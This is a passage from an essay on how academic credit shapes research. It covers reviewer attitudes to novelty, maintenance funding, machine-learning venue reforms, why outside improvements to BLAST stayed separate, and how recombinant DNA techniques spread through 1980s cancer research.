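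Boudreau and colleagues assigned evaluators to proposals at random but could not randomize novelty, so their evidence on novelty is weaker than the rest of their experiment. They concede that very novel proposals may have been worse on average. Their most secure finding is that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work, by about a point from one end of the range to the other, probably because they could see more of the flaws. This could matter for shared tools, because specialists judging a plan to improve a program they all use would easily see the plan's flaws.

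### Small new methods, distant ideas and consolidation

Reviewers may prefer moderate novelty, which would reconcile these results. They would reward a new method that resembles existing ones but mark down both distant ideas and consolidation. A field with such reviewers would produce many variations on familiar methods, few real departures and little merging, which is close to what the complaint about credit describes.

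Boudreau and colleagues found that the scores of grant proposals rise with novelty and then fall. The evidence that grant reviewers give lower scores to ideas far from existing work is fairly consistent. The evidence on journals is mixed, because the editors studied by Teplitskiy and colleagues preferred more novel manuscripts.

Wang and colleagues count a paper as at least moderately novel if it cites together journals that no earlier paper had cited together, which only about one paper in ten does. Their moderately novel papers waited even longer for recognition than the highly novel ones, taking at least nine years to gain a clear advantage. Within their own field, they had 11% lower odds than ordinary papers of being top-cited. These results do not necessarily contradict the idea that moderate novelty is rewarded, because many modest contributions would not count as novel on this measure.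 A paper presenting the hundredth program for a familiar analysis will probably cite the same journals as the previous 99 and so score zero, as will a careful comparison of all hundred programs.

Studies based on reference lists therefore put many new methods and most consolidation in the same "ordinary" group, so they can't show whether reviewers prefer one to the other. The subject terms that Boudreau and colleagues used have a similar weakness, since a new statistical method and an update to an old one may have identical terms. Their competition also asked for new hypotheses, so it attracted no maintenance proposals.

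That leaves the ICLR reviews as the main evidence that consolidation does badly in review, and they are suggestive at best. A better test would show some reviewers versions of papers that present the work as a new method, and show others versions that present the same work as an improvement to an existing method. If the new-method versions scored higher, the difference would directly estimate the extra credit. Until someone runs such a test, it is reasonable to believe that a new method usually earns more credit than a merged improvement, but the five-to-one ratio in the earlier example has no empirical backing.

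### Grants for new tools and for upkeep

Public grant programmes also appear wary of risk. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reviews studies which found that the European Research Council penalised high-risk research and that a Swiss programme gave lower ratings and fewer awards to scientists who do novel research. One proposed explanation is that panels focus too much on whether a project is feasible and what could go wrong.

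Maintenance fits poorly with a typical research grant, which pays for answering a question within a few years, because upkeep answers no research question and has no end date. It should otherwise appeal to such panels, since few projects are more feasible than keeping a program working. According to the same review, evaluations based on productivity discourage novel research because risky projects yield fewer papers. Maintenance may yield none, so a panel that counts papers would treat it at least as harshly.

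Some funders have therefore set up separate programmes. In 2019 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, an American philanthropic organisation, opened Essential Open Source Software for Science to help maintain and document programs that biomedical researchers already used. In 2022 the US National Science Foundation launched Pathways to Enable Open-Source Ecosystems for organisations that manage open-source projects. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, also started in 2022, pays for work on widely used open-source software whether or not scientists depend on it.

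It is hard to tell what such grants achieve from the funded projects alone, because funders choose software that already has many users, and much of it would have survived without the money. A fairer comparison would follow projects that narrowly won a grant and projects that narrowly missed one, and count how many improvements from outside contributors each had merged a few years later.

A maintenance grant could make maintainers willing to take on a researcher's improvement by paying them for the work. But in the earlier model, she would still do better by publishing separately, so she would not offer it. To change her decision, a funder would have to reward her for merging the improvement or make merging a condition of her own grant. Maintenance grants should help most where researchers already want to contribute but the maintainers have no time to respond.

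If a funder pays to maintain a program for two years and then stops, users who chose it partly because it was well maintained may be locked in to it as it gets worse.

### What conferences and journals have changed

Several machine learning venues give credit for contributions other than new methods. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that opened in 2022, asks reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. It does not require novelty, so it could accept a careful comparison that confirms what most people suspected.

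Authors who publish in a journal may still want the prestige of a large conference, and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) now lets some of them present their journal papers at its meeting. NeurIPS (2026) announced that its 2026 meeting would include 88 such papers, 64 of them from Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR). The 2025 meeting had 5,290 posters, so the TMLR papers are a small addition. Many of them may introduce new methods, since TMLR welcomes those too.

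NeurIPS has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021. It received 1,995 submissions in 2025, about one for every eleven in the main track. It accepted 25.3% of submissions in 2024, about the same as the main track's 24.5% in 2025, so it is not an easy route to publication. The track gives people who build test data a place to publish, which should help a field share its tests. But a new benchmark is also a new tool, and someone who builds the twentieth benchmark for a task can publish there, while someone who keeps the first one free of errors has nothing new to submit. The track could therefore divide researchers among more tests, just as credit for new methods may divide them among more methods.

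By 2026 the organisers had renamed it the evaluations and datasets track. NeurIPS doesn't let authors submit a paper to two tracks or move it between them later, so someone who compares existing methods must decide in advance which reviewers are more likely to value the work. NeurIPS now invites some of this work to the main track more explicitly. *Call For Papers 2026* encourages in-depth analysis of existing methods, provided that it gives new insight into their limitations or behaviour. This covers showing that a popular method fails on some kinds of data, but it doesn't obviously cover merging two programs, or testing ten methods and finding that the standard one already works well.

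Since 2018 the organisers of a reproducibility challenge have also invited people, many of them students, to repeat the main experiments of published machine-learning papers. Journals have published some of the reports, which rewards testing, though mostly for people at the start of their careers. But a report that a method works as described does not help merge it with competing methods.

All these reforms give credit for papers. They may help researchers find out which methods work, which is useful where people use a poor tool because they don't know of a better one. They do much less to encourage researchers to merge improvements into shared tools, since that work usually means changing someone else's program and leaves no paper to submit.

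### More submissions, and possibly cheaper ones

Meanwhile, the main tracks have grown rapidly. Jung and colleagues report 490 ICLR submissions in 2017 and 8,629 in 2025, an average increase of about 43% a year. A forum user called root, in *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, gives 19,797 for 2026, but the apparent doubling in one year is uncertain because the two sources may not count the same kinds of submission. NeurIPS received 21,575 valid main-track submissions in 2025.

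These numbers include resubmissions, so there is less new work than they imply. If a paper had a 24.5% chance each time, and the decisions were independent, four attempts would give it about a two-in-three chance of acceptance somewhere. Decisions are not independent, but they depend partly on luck. Afzal and colleagues cite a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers both judged. The more decisions depend on luck, the more a researcher gains from submitting several papers, and turning each idea into a separate method produces more papers than merging ideas.

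Growth may also change how reviewers judge papers. Afzal and colleagues argue that overloaded reviewers fall back on vague verdicts such as "not novel enough", though they did not measure whether reviewers assigned more papers use the phrase more often. If they are right, a consolidation paper would be easy to criticize this way because it openly builds on existing methods.

AI assistance may be increasing the number of papers, since language models can now help to write code, run experiments and draft text. Submission counts are weak evidence for this, because ICLR was growing quickly well before such assistance was useful, as more people and money entered the field. In June 2026 NeurIPS (2026) announced that papers in its position track, which publishes arguments about the field, had to be substantially human-written, saying that AI writing posed an acute risk to peer review. But position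 papers don't require experiments, so the rule is limited evidence about AI's effect on the number of papers proposing new methods.

Ideas for new methods have become easy to generate. Sternlicht and colleagues gave a 2025 language model only the name of a research area and asked it to write an abstract presenting a novel idea. A computer science professor compared 30 of these abstracts with abstracts of highly rated ICLR papers, without knowing which were which. The professor preferred the human idea every time and judged none of the generated ones novel. In 25 of the 30 pairs, the strongest automatic judge in the study had failed to pick the human idea. The comparison used only one expert and an older model that could not search the literature, so current systems may well do better.

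Liu and Zhai note that some automated research systems check each idea for novelty and use the result to decide which to pursue, so a novelty requirement can also apply before any human reviewer sees a paper. Such a system would tend to discard a proposal to merge two programs, even a useful one. It could also let old ideas through in new combinations. Two of the measures that Liu and Zhai tested recognised copies and paraphrases of a paper almost perfectly. But when Liu and Zhai scattered a quarter of the paper's claims among earlier publications, the measures correctly lowered its novelty score in only 66% and 53% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing.

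Reducing the time it takes to produce a paper does not by itself make new methods more attractive than common tools. The researcher in the earlier example has twelve months, and needs eight to build a tool or two to learn the common one, plus two for each finding. If AI halves all these times, she can build a tool and make eight findings, or learn the common tool and make eleven. The common tool still brings her more reward whenever a finding earns more than about 1.7 units, as before. If AI halves only the building time, she can build a tool and make four findings, or make five with the common tool, which is now the better choice only if a finding earns more than 5 units. The effect on convergence therefore depends on which tasks AI speeds up most. AI could equally reduce the work of rewriting an improvement to fit a shared program, which would make merging easier.

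## BLAST: why academic improvements stayed outside the shared program

Many outsiders have improved BLAST, the program that biologists use to search databases of DNA and protein sequences. In *Incentives and Integration In Scientific Software Production*, Howison and Herbsleb (2013) found that the program's maintainers merged code from two computer companies and a volunteer, but none of the code that academics had written for credit.

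### How BLAST works and who maintains it

A biologist who has sequenced an unfamiliar gene usually wants to know whether similar genes have been found before. BLAST compares her sequence with those in a database such as GenBank, a public collection of DNA sequences, and lists the most similar ones. If one belongs to a gene that biologists already understand, she has a first guess about what her gene does.

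Exact comparison with a whole database is slow, so BLAST uses a shortcut described in *Basic Local Alignment Search Tool* (Altschul, Gish and colleagues, 1990). For DNA, it cuts the query into short overlapping "words", often 12 letters long, and scans the database for them. When it finds one, it extends the match in both directions, adding 5 points for each pair of identical letters and subtracting 4 for each mismatch. A 12-letter match starts at 60 points, and extending it by ten letters, two of them mismatched, raises the score to 92. BLAST stops extending when the score falls a set amount below its highest value so far. It also estimates how often a match that good would occur by chance.

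Three of BLAST's five inventors worked at the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), a US government institute that runs GenBank, and the other two were at universities. NCBI staff, mostly people with doctorates who moved from research into software, still maintain the program. BLAST is in the public domain, so anyone may change it and distribute the result. According to *A BLAST from the past*, BLAST quickly became the standard because it was much faster than its main competitor, FASTA, and gave users a meaningful statistical analysis of the results.

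### The improvements that NCBI merged

Howison and Herbsleb searched the literature and the web for versions of BLAST, and asked everyone they interviewed about others, including unpublished ones. They held seven interviews with eight people, covering seven versions. Two of these were NCBI's own, the original program and a complete rewrite called BLAST+. They identified four more improvements but could not get interviews about them. One of the four was private company code, which several interviewees believed to exist but had not seen. Excluding NCBI's two versions and the private code leaves eight outside versions that people could obtain. NCBI merged the code of three and left out the other five.

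Digital Equipment Corporation, which Compaq later bought, made one of the merged versions. A marketing group there worked with the company's engineers to make BLAST run faster on Digital's Alpha computers, and used the results to sell the machines. The company routinely sent such improvements back to a program's original authors, so that it no longer had to maintain its own version. Customers were also more confident using code that came from NCBI.

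Apple had much the same reasons. Working with the biotechnology company Genentech, it adapted BLAST to the processor in its G4 computers. According to a 2002 press release, the result, A/G BLAST, ran five times as fast as standard BLAST on the nearest competing desktop. Apple gave the source code away and never published a paper about it. Apple wanted NCBI to adopt the changes, partly because its customers found the official version easier to justify in their own papers. It eventually invited the NCBI developers to its headquarters to hear how the changes worked, and soon afterwards they added the changes to the main program.

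A biologist who preferred his Apple laptop to the Alpha workstations in his office wrote the third merged version. During his daily train commute, he adapted BLAST to Mac OS X, then a new operating system, because he enjoyed doing it. He had to repeat some of the work whenever NCBI released a new version, so he was happy to hand it over. Apple put him in touch with someone at NCBI, and he later found that the main program included his changes.

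### The improvements that stayed separate

Warren Gish, one of the inventors of BLAST, left NCBI for a tenure-track post at Washington University in St. Louis and continued developing the program there as WU-BLAST. His version allowed gaps in a match. If one of two related genes has lost a few letters, everything after the loss is shifted out of alignment, and a program that cannot insert a gap reports two short matches instead of one long one. Gish (2003) dates the first gapped release to May 1996, more than a year before NCBI's. NCBI then wrote its own code for gapped searches.

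Two academics, Vouzis and Sahinidis, adapted BLAST+ to graphics processors, which do many calculations at once. Their version, GPU-BLAST, gives identical results and is nearly four times as fast as BLAST running one step at a time. Neither considers himself a biologist, and they wanted to make computations faster. They published a paper, put the code on their own website and asked anyone who used it to cite them.

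Howison and Herbsleb did not interview the developers of the remaining three programs, FSA-BLAST, CS-BLAST and CUDA-BLAST. These developers had all published papers and posted the code on their own websites, so Howison and Herbsleb inferred that they wanted academic credit. This is weak evidence of motive, since NCBI also published a paper about BLAST+, mainly to announce and document it. By the time of the study, the download links for the two older programs of the three were dead.

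NCBI took up ideas from the academic versions without using their code. This borrowing is hard to trace because many of the ideas were older than the versions that made them popular. The inventors had already tried a gapped version in 1990 and doubted that it was an improvement. Gish, in *BLAST From the Past*, recalls that Altschul, who was still at NCBI, had results supporting his statistical approach to gaps by early 1995. FSA-BLAST sped up protein searches with a finite automaton, which recognises many words in one pass, but the original BLAST had also used an automaton. Camacho, Coulouris and colleagues (2009), in *BLAST+*, cited the newer design but instead sped up searches by cutting long queries into pieces.

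### Four explanations

Howison and Herbsleb considered four explanations for why NCBI merged some code and not the rest.

NCBI may have merged only the improvements that would help most users. Howison and Herbsleb rejected this explanation because several of the improvements left out, especially gapped searches, were useful to almost everyone. Their objection is weaker for the graphics-processor versions, which help only people with the right hardware. *GPU-Acceleration of Sequence Homology Searches with Database Subsequence Clustering* estimates that GPU-BLAST and a similar program are at most about twice as fast as ordinary BLAST using a full processor chip. That estimate comes from the developers of a rival program, but if it is roughly right, NCBI could reasonably have decided that the extra speed did not justify the maintenance.

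Some code may have been too much trouble to merge, but upkeep seems to have been the bigger obstacle. The people interviewed talked much more about maintaining code than about merging it. BLAST+ consists of separate modules, so it should be easier to add to than the original code, which was closer to a single block. Yet all three merged improvements were to the original code, while GPU-BLAST, the only one built on BLAST+, stayed outside. GPU-BLAST is only one case, so it can't settle the matter.

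NCBI had good reason to worry about both problems. Camacho and colleagues listed the Compaq and Apple enhancements among many additions that users valued but that together had made the old code "fragile and difficult to maintain". The demand for credit may also make merging harder. Howison and Herbsleb point out that an academic contribution has to be large enough to fill a paper, and large changes are harder to merge than small ones. An author might therefore make an improvement large enough to publish, and NCBI might then refuse it purely because of the work involved in merging it.

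Most contributors said they wanted to merge their improvements into NCBI's official program, since they knew that upkeep was a burden and that users preferred the official version. But their willingness depended on whom users would cite afterwards. One said that ideally NCBI would write a new paper with the improvers and ask everyone to cite it from then on, though the contributor's tone suggested that NCBI might not like the idea.

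One explanation is a conflict over credit. Biologists who use BLAST cite the original BLAST papers, and the academics expected this to continue after a merge, leaving them with few citations for the work they had handed over. A joint paper would have earned them citations but could have drawn citations away from NCBI's existing papers. One interviewee worried that "improvements would be consumed". Howison and Herbsleb preferred this explanation because it fitted every case and was the one the interviewees gave.

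WU-BLAST is a less convincing example than it looks, however, because its licence was a separate obstacle to merging. Gish (1996) announced the gapped version in *WU-BLAST 2.0a software available*, noting that the software was under copyright and its source code was unavailable. By 2003 it shared almost no code with NCBI's version, and nobody could modify or redistribute it without the university's written consent. Academics could use it free, but O'Reilly's *WU-BLAST Reference* (2012) notes that companies had to pay. Merging it into a public-domain program would have meant giving up that income. Howison and Herbsleb mention that Gish later sold commercial licences through his own company, but they do not consider the licence as a reason for the separation.

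GPU-BLAST is therefore the only academic version for which there is an interview and no obvious legal barrier. Apple helped with two of the three merged versions, so the three are not fully independent of each other. Both companies had staff who dealt with NCBI directly, whereas the GPU-BLAST developers did not ask NCBI for help with their code. Personal contact might partly explain why the companies' versions were merged and GPU-BLAST was not.

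The search method also favours the pattern that Howison and Herbsleb found, because a separate academic version leaves behind a paper and a website. A small fix that a graduate student emailed to NCBI, and that NCBI merged, would probably leave no trace in the literature. Asking interviewees about unpublished versions would catch some merged improvements, but probably not small ones. The study is therefore good evidence that concern about credit can keep an improvement outside a shared program, but not of how often it does.

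### Why money caused less trouble than reputation

Two programmers who sell a program for $100,000 can agree to split the money 60–40, and the buyer doesn't need to know who wrote which part. They can't split citations this way, because other researchers decide whom to cite. Reputation also builds slowly, through years of these decisions. Someone who improved a program and wanted a fair share of the credit might have to correct every author who cited only the original paper.

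This explains part of the contrast, but Apple and Compaq had little money to divide with NCBI because the two sides wanted different things. The companies made their money by selling computers, which sold better if the official BLAST ran fast on them, and NCBI got a faster program.

When the software itself is the source of income, money instead discourages people from contributing to the shared program. WU-BLAST's licence fees depended on keeping it separate, and interviewees believed that companies kept their improvements secret for a competitive advantage. Contributing may depend on whether people still get their reward once their work is no longer distinguishable from the rest of the shared program. Apple did, and so did the volunteer on the train, because he had already enjoyed doing the work.

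Howison and Herbsleb also explain why reputation works well as a reward in open-source software, where programmers contribute to shared projects partly to become known. Open-source projects keep a public record of who wrote each change, so a contributor's work stays visible after a merge. But when NCBI merged outside code into BLAST, its staff entered the changes under their own usernames. Camacho and colleagues named a Compaq engineer and credited a group at Apple, but a mention like that would not help an academic much in a tenure review.

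Open-source programmers are also judged as programmers, so even a ten-line repair can add to their reputation. But academics need papers and citations, and a paper's author list doesn't change after publication, so people who later improve a program can't be added to the paper that everyone cites.

Howison and Herbsleb suggest several remedies. Funders could pay directly for merging, on condition that the groups write a joint paper for users to cite. Journals could refuse to publish an improvement to a shared program until its authors had merged it. This would give the maintainers a great deal of power over other people's publications, though, and someone would have to pay them for the extra work. A gentler option is for the program to record whose code ran in an analysis and print the right citations. Herbsleb and Howison's group later worked on a tool to measure how much scientists use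 each program, because software authors badly need evidence of use, as The Carpentries' *Rewarding Software Sharing by Mapping Scientific Software* (2015) explains.

### After the modular rewrite

NCBI released BLAST+, a redesign of BLAST, in 2009, and one of its main aims was to make the code easy to modify. Howison, in *Academic reputation and scientific software development*, compared innovation before and after the redesign and found little change. Outsiders kept making separate versions and describing them in papers instead of improving individual modules, which suggests that technical difficulty had not been the main obstacle. NCBI's own developers did benefit, and used the new library to build a faster search for closely related DNA sequences.

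Later work mostly follows the same pattern. *High speed BLASTN* presents another accelerated version as a separate tool. *iBLAST* describes a program that updates an old search when new sequences arrive and calls NCBI's programs from outside as "black-box routines". These examples don't rule out academic contributions to BLAST+ itself, since small merged changes rarely lead to papers.

Academics have also collaborated on code that connects BLAST+ to other software. Galaxy, a platform on which biologists run analysis programs, needs a small piece of such code, called a wrapper, for each program. *NCBI BLAST+ integrated into Galaxy* reports that an international team came to develop the BLAST+ wrappers, helped by a move to GitHub, which hosts code and records who changed what. This fits the argument about visible contributions, but the collaboration could also have happened because wrappers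 are easier to merge than new search algorithms.

*Making Software Work Sustainable for the Academic Research Group*, by Sutherland, Neang and Lee, offers a better challenge to the finding. The researchers spent years observing an oceanography group and a radio cosmology group and interviewed 29 people. The cosmologists are trying to detect a faint signal from hydrogen in the early universe. Several laboratories contribute to the same analysis software, and an error in it would affect everyone's results. The cosmologists review one another's changes and write tests and tutorials for the shared code, though they are less strict about code for quick plots.

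The cosmologists want credit as much as the developers of GPU-BLAST did, but for what they learn about the universe. They also depend on each other's code, and Whitley thought this kind of dependence would lead a field to share its procedures. Sutherland and colleagues chose groups that had already improved their software practices, so the cosmologists may be unusual. Still, their example suggests that the conflict over credit is sharpest when researchers want to be known for the software itself.

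### Users stayed with NCBI's version

Biologists still settled on a common program. *blastjs* (Page, MacLean and Schudoma, 2016) described BLAST+ as the most widely used method for searching sequence databases, and by January 2024 the original BLAST paper had more than 109,000 citations. WU-BLAST also had a loyal following, and ZFIN's *BLAST Programs* page offers it for searching zebrafish sequences. But most users preferred what interviewees called "real BLAST", partly because it made results easier to compare. *Divide and Conquer (DC) BLAST* notes that some faster alternatives report different significance values from NCBI's for the same search.

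Keeping improvements separate hurt users mainly by limiting what the common program could do. Those who kept to the official version waited more than a year longer for gapped searches. Developers also duplicated work, and *Local Alignment Tool Based on Hadoop Framework and GPU Architecture* lists three separate versions of BLAST's protein search for graphics processors. Few of the separate versions lasted long enough to draw many users away. Howison and Herbsleb found that developers rarely announced that a project had ended and usually just stopped updating its website.

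## Cancer research: a standard set of techniques spreads in the 1980s

Unlike the academics who improved BLAST, who wanted credit for software, most cancer researchers of the early 1980s wanted credit for discoveries about cancer. Within a few years, many of them had adopted the same techniques for manipulating DNA. The sociologist Joan Fujimura described how this happened in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988) and argued that the techniques spread together with a theory of what causes cancer.

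### Recombinant DNA and oncogenes

A gene is a stretch of DNA, a long molecule in which the order of four chemical units, or "letters", holds the instructions for making a cell's proteins. In the early 1970s biologists had no practical way to isolate most animal genes. Creager points out in *Recipes for recombining DNA* that one mammalian gene may make up only a ten-millionth of the animal's DNA.

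Recombinant DNA techniques get around this by having bacteria copy the gene. The biologist first cuts the DNA with a restriction enzyme, a protein that recognises one short sequence of letters and cuts wherever it occurs. EcoRI, for example, recognises a sequence of six letters. With four possible letters at each position, that sequence occurs by chance about once every 4⁶, or 4,096, letters, so a typical piece can hold only a few genes. The cuts leave loose ends that stick to any other end made by the same enzyme, so the biologist can join a piece of frog DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome. A second enzyme then seals the joins.

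She then mixes the plasmids with bacteria treated to absorb them, and adds an antibiotic. Only bacteria that took up a plasmid survive, because the plasmid carries a gene for resistance. Each survivor grows into a colony full of copies of the inserted DNA. Biologists call this cloning a gene. She still has to find the colonies that contain the gene she wants, often with a probe, a labelled piece of matching DNA.

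In *DNA cloning*, Stanley Cohen (2013; not the Cohen who wrote about novelty) recalls that he and Herbert Boyer planned the first of these experiments on napkins in a Waikiki delicatessen. They published the result in November 1973, and by then their laboratories had also done most of the work of cloning frog genes. Other biologists added ways to read the order of letters in a gene (sequencing) and to move a gene into living cells to see what it does.

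Cancer is a group of more than a hundred diseases in which cells grow out of control. In the late 1970s, two groups of researchers were looking for its causes in DNA. Tumor virologists, who study viruses that cause cancer in animals, claimed that normal cells contain genes that can make the cell cancerous if triggered. Some molecular biologists, including Robert Weinberg, were using gene transfer to study tumors not caused by viruses. By 1983, Weinberg's group claimed that both lines of work had found the same class of genes. The normal version of such a gene is called a proto-oncogene, and the version that contributes to cancer is called an oncogene.

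### The bandwagon and how Fujimura studied it

Fujimura collected her material until 1986. She interviewed scientists, technicians, students, administrators at funding agencies and managers of a biotechnology company. She also watched people work in university and company laboratories, took part in tumor biology courses, and read journals, supply catalogues and laboratory manuals. She quotes her interviewees at length but does not count how many gave each reason for changing their research, so her study is better evidence of how they came to change it than of which reason was most common.

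Before the mid-1970s, immunologists, endocrinologists, biochemists and classical geneticists each studied cancer with their own techniques. Geneticists, for example, bred inbred mice and transplanted tumors between them. By 1984, large numbers of people and organisations had committed money and staff to the molecular approach. Fujimura calls this a bandwagon.

Her explanation is that newcomers could adopt a standardized package of a theory and a set of techniques. Laboratories could use the techniques to manipulate a gene, and the oncogene theory to decide which gene to manipulate and why, and to interpret the result.

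The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983, and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. Some of that growth may be relabelling, since the NIH only introduced the category in 1983 and researchers had good reason to put a fashionable word in their proposals. NIH support for genetic manipulation in cancer research, a broader category less open to this objection, rose from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987. Neither set of figures measures what share of all cancer researchers used the techniques, so they are better evidence that this part of the field grew very fast than that the whole field converged. Research with no ties to molecular biology also continued.

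### From golden hands to mail order

A powerful technique can stay in a few laboratories if it is hard to do. Molecular biologists once separated pieces of DNA by size in a centrifuge, but few tried because doing it well took "golden hands." Many more did such experiments once companies sold equipment for electrophoresis, which uses an electric current to pull DNA through a gel. Walter Gilbert, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on sequencing, tested how hard his method was to learn by giving a gene to a student who had never sequenced anything. Seven months later, the student had correctly worked out about 1,000 letters of DNA.

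Suppliers further reduced the work laboratories had to do. By the early 1980s a laboratory could order restriction enzymes from a catalogue instead of purifying its own. The first automatic DNA synthesizer, a machine that makes short pieces of DNA to order, went on sale in 1981, and by 1984 there were seven more reliable models. By 1986 machines could do sequencing that had once been enough work for a thesis.

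Oncogene researchers also gave away their materials. One told Fujimura that a technician in the laboratory had worked full-time making and posting probes for two genes, until the researchers handed the stocks to the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit organisation that stores biological samples. Anyone could then order a probe for the cost of upkeep and shipping. This relieved the researchers of a burden, much as Apple was relieved of one when NCBI took over its changes to BLAST. But unlike the academics who improved BLAST, the oncogene researchers had little reason to fear losing credit, because their reputations rested on their discoveries about the genes. Every laboratory that ordered a probe was also likely to work on their theory.

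### Problems a laboratory could finish

A radiation biologist needs a research question before even cheap techniques are useful. In a 1983 review article, the tumor virologist J. Michael Bishop suggested research linking oncogenes to cancer-causing chemicals, inherited disease, normal growth and evolution. Specialists in each of these areas could add a genetic question to their work without changing subjects.

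Fujimura describes a senior researcher who had studied for years how radiation makes cultured cells cancerous. After the excitement about oncogenes, he sent a student to a nearby laboratory to learn recombinant DNA techniques. The student would test whether radiation mutates or moves proto-oncogenes, and whether radiation damage helps a viral oncogene enter the cell's DNA. The student learned a marketable skill, and the researcher gained a new line of work while keeping his old one.

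Fujimura calls such projects "doable problems". They need experiments that the laboratory can carry out with the people and equipment it can get, and results that somebody will publish and fund. A researcher in an oncogene laboratory described his work as identifying the protein, cloning its gene, and then sequencing the gene. He admitted that this might not solve cancer, but he was fairly sure he would learn something.

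Researchers had deadlines, so it mattered that they could forecast results. A tumor virologist said that funders would turn down anyone who told them to expect no progress for five years. New professors needed preliminary data even to apply for a grant. Most oncogene researchers published between two and fifteen papers a year, depending on their seniority and the size of their laboratory. A researcher who spent several years inventing another way to study cancer genes would have given up most of those papers. In the earlier example of a researcher with twelve months to spend, the common tool is the better choice when it is quick to learn and each finding earns enough credit. Oncogene research in the early 1980s seems to have met both conditions.

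### Why funders, students and companies joined

The National Cancer Institute (NCI), the part of the NIH that pays for most of its cancer research, had its own reasons to like the theory. It had spent almost $1 billion on a programme to find viruses that cause human cancer. An outside committee severely criticised the programme in 1974, and the NCI decided to break it up in 1980. The institute's director, Vincent DeVita, could use oncogenes to argue that the money had been well spent, because the virus research had led to the discovery of genes present in everyone. Oncogenes were also easy to explain. DeVita told Fujimura that members of Congress would fall asleep if he tried to explain molecular genetics, but paid attention when he told them they carried genes that could cause cancer.

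Tumor virologists, whose funding had suffered from the criticism, could move to human genes and still use their expertise. Students chose the work because it offered funding and jobs. One student was studying the immune system when his professor told him, "There's the funding, go for it." He wrote a grant proposal on an oncogene, reasoning that he could always change later. Once there were enough laboratories to buy reagents for oncogene work, companies started selling them, which made it cheaper for other laboratories to begin such work.

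Fujimura argues that by 1984 people joined mainly because so many others had. Some of this was a network effect, since each new user made the techniques more useful to others by adding to the demand for supplies, the pool of trained people and the stock of published sequences. But the NCI's money would have attracted people even without these benefits, and her interviews are not enough to separate the two effects.

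### Teaching the techniques

Many of the details that made cloning work did not appear in papers. Researchers passed them on in letters, phone calls and notes from meetings. In 1980 Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a research institute on Long Island, offered a three-week summer course on cloning genes from higher organisms. According to Creager, 172 people applied for 16 places.

James Watson, the institute's director, wanted to turn the course into a book. Tom Maniatis, who taught it and whose laboratory led the development of the methods, was "terribly reluctant" because it was one more thing to do, he recalled in a Harvard article on the centenary of the university's biochemical sciences tutorial. Watson insisted and recruited Joe Sambrook to help. *Molecular Cloning: A Laboratory Manual*, by Maniatis, Ed Fritsch and Sambrook, came out in 1982 with step-by-step recipes, drawings showing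 where to put one's hands, and enough biology for readers to work out why an experiment had failed. It sold more than 5,000 copies in its first month and over 200,000 across all its editions.

The manual is a clear case of consolidation, since its authors mostly compiled and checked other people's procedures and seldom devised new ones. They received far more recognition than one would expect from the complaint about credit. During the 1990s researchers cited the manual's editions more than ten thousand times a year. The inventors lost some credit because biologists began to cite the manual instead of the original papers, and the authors apologised in the preface to people whose methods they could not trace. One of the BLAST contributors feared this kind of loss when he worried that improvements would be "consumed". Nancy Hopkins, who had argued for the course and taught it with Maniatis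 and Fritsch in its first year, later felt that she should have had the chance to be an author.

Such rewards are hard to predict. None of the three authors expected the book to be so influential, and it took a powerful director to get it written. Keeping it current was even harder. The publisher planned a second edition for 1984 but did not release it until 1989, four years after the invention of the polymerase chain reaction, which copies DNA in a test tube and changed how people cloned genes.

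Laboratories also adapted the recipes. Helen Donis-Keller, an assistant on the 1980 course, later had her forty-person laboratory retest published procedures, change the amounts where necessary and write its own manual. Her group used the same method as other biologists but standardized the details only within the laboratory.

### Did the techniques spread because they worked better?

The simplest alternative to Fujimura's account is that recombinant DNA let biologists do things they could not do before, so they would have adopted it under almost any system of rewards. Early demand for the technique supports this. Requests for Stanley Cohen's plasmid began to arrive as soon as news spread that it could carry animal genes. The first recipient was David Hogness, a distinguished Stanford biochemist who had been trying without success to clone fruit-fly DNA with a different carrier. He could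 see the new plasmid's advantage without a theory of cancer or a new grant programme, and his group used it to clone the DNA by late 1974.

Biologists in almost every other discipline also took up the techniques, most of them without the oncogene theory. Cancer researchers would probably have adopted recombinant DNA without it too, though perhaps more slowly and for more varied purposes. Safety rules also affected the timing. The NIH at first required special containment facilities for cloning the DNA of higher organisms, and few universities had them. It began to relax the rules in 1978, shortly before the bandwagon started to grow, so some of the rapid spread may have come from researchers whom the rules had held back.

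Molecular biologists already favored quick results before the grant system of the 1980s. According to *A Behind-the-Scenes Story of Precision Medicine*, from 1953 onward they chose questions they could answer in days, weeks or at most months. They may have liked doable problems because they had made progress by working on them.

Still, better techniques do not fully explain why so many people applied them to oncogenes. Even if the techniques were the best way to study genes, studying genes was not necessarily the best way to study cancer. In 1984 *Science* still called the evidence that oncogenes cause human cancers circumstantial, and nobody had developed a treatment based on them. Students who chose the subject for its grants and job prospects did so without proof that it would help patients. Most plausibly, the techniques spread because they worked, while rewards for fast, publishable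 findings influenced how many cancer researchers used them and for what purpose.

Fujimura studied a single success, so her evidence can't show how much the theory and the techniques each contributed. A useful comparison would be a package with an equally attractive theory but unreliable techniques, or good techniques that arrived without a theory from which to draw research problems. She says it is an open question whether packages of theory and techniques matter in other bandwagons.

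### What the bandwagon displaced

The NCI expected little growth in its budget, so more money for molecular work meant less for something else. DeVita said in 1983 that the institute had cut chemotherapy research by about 30% over six years, on scientific grounds, because some of it was no longer necessary. Oncogene projects can't have absorbed much of that money by then, since the NIH listed only $5.5 million for them in 1983. But DeVita put the NCI's spending on molecular genetics more broadly at $198 million in 1984.

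Institutions also changed direction. Memorial Sloan-Kettering, the largest American centre devoted to cancer, moved from immunology to molecular biology under a new head, who replaced its leaders with molecular biologists. One senior researcher complained that young scientists were doing superficial work, avoiding fundamental problems and adding small pieces to a "well-plowed field". This resembles Kitcher's worry about everyone choosing the same approach. But nobody knows whether the neglected lines of research would have produced more, and people who had lost funding had an obvious interest in saying they would have.

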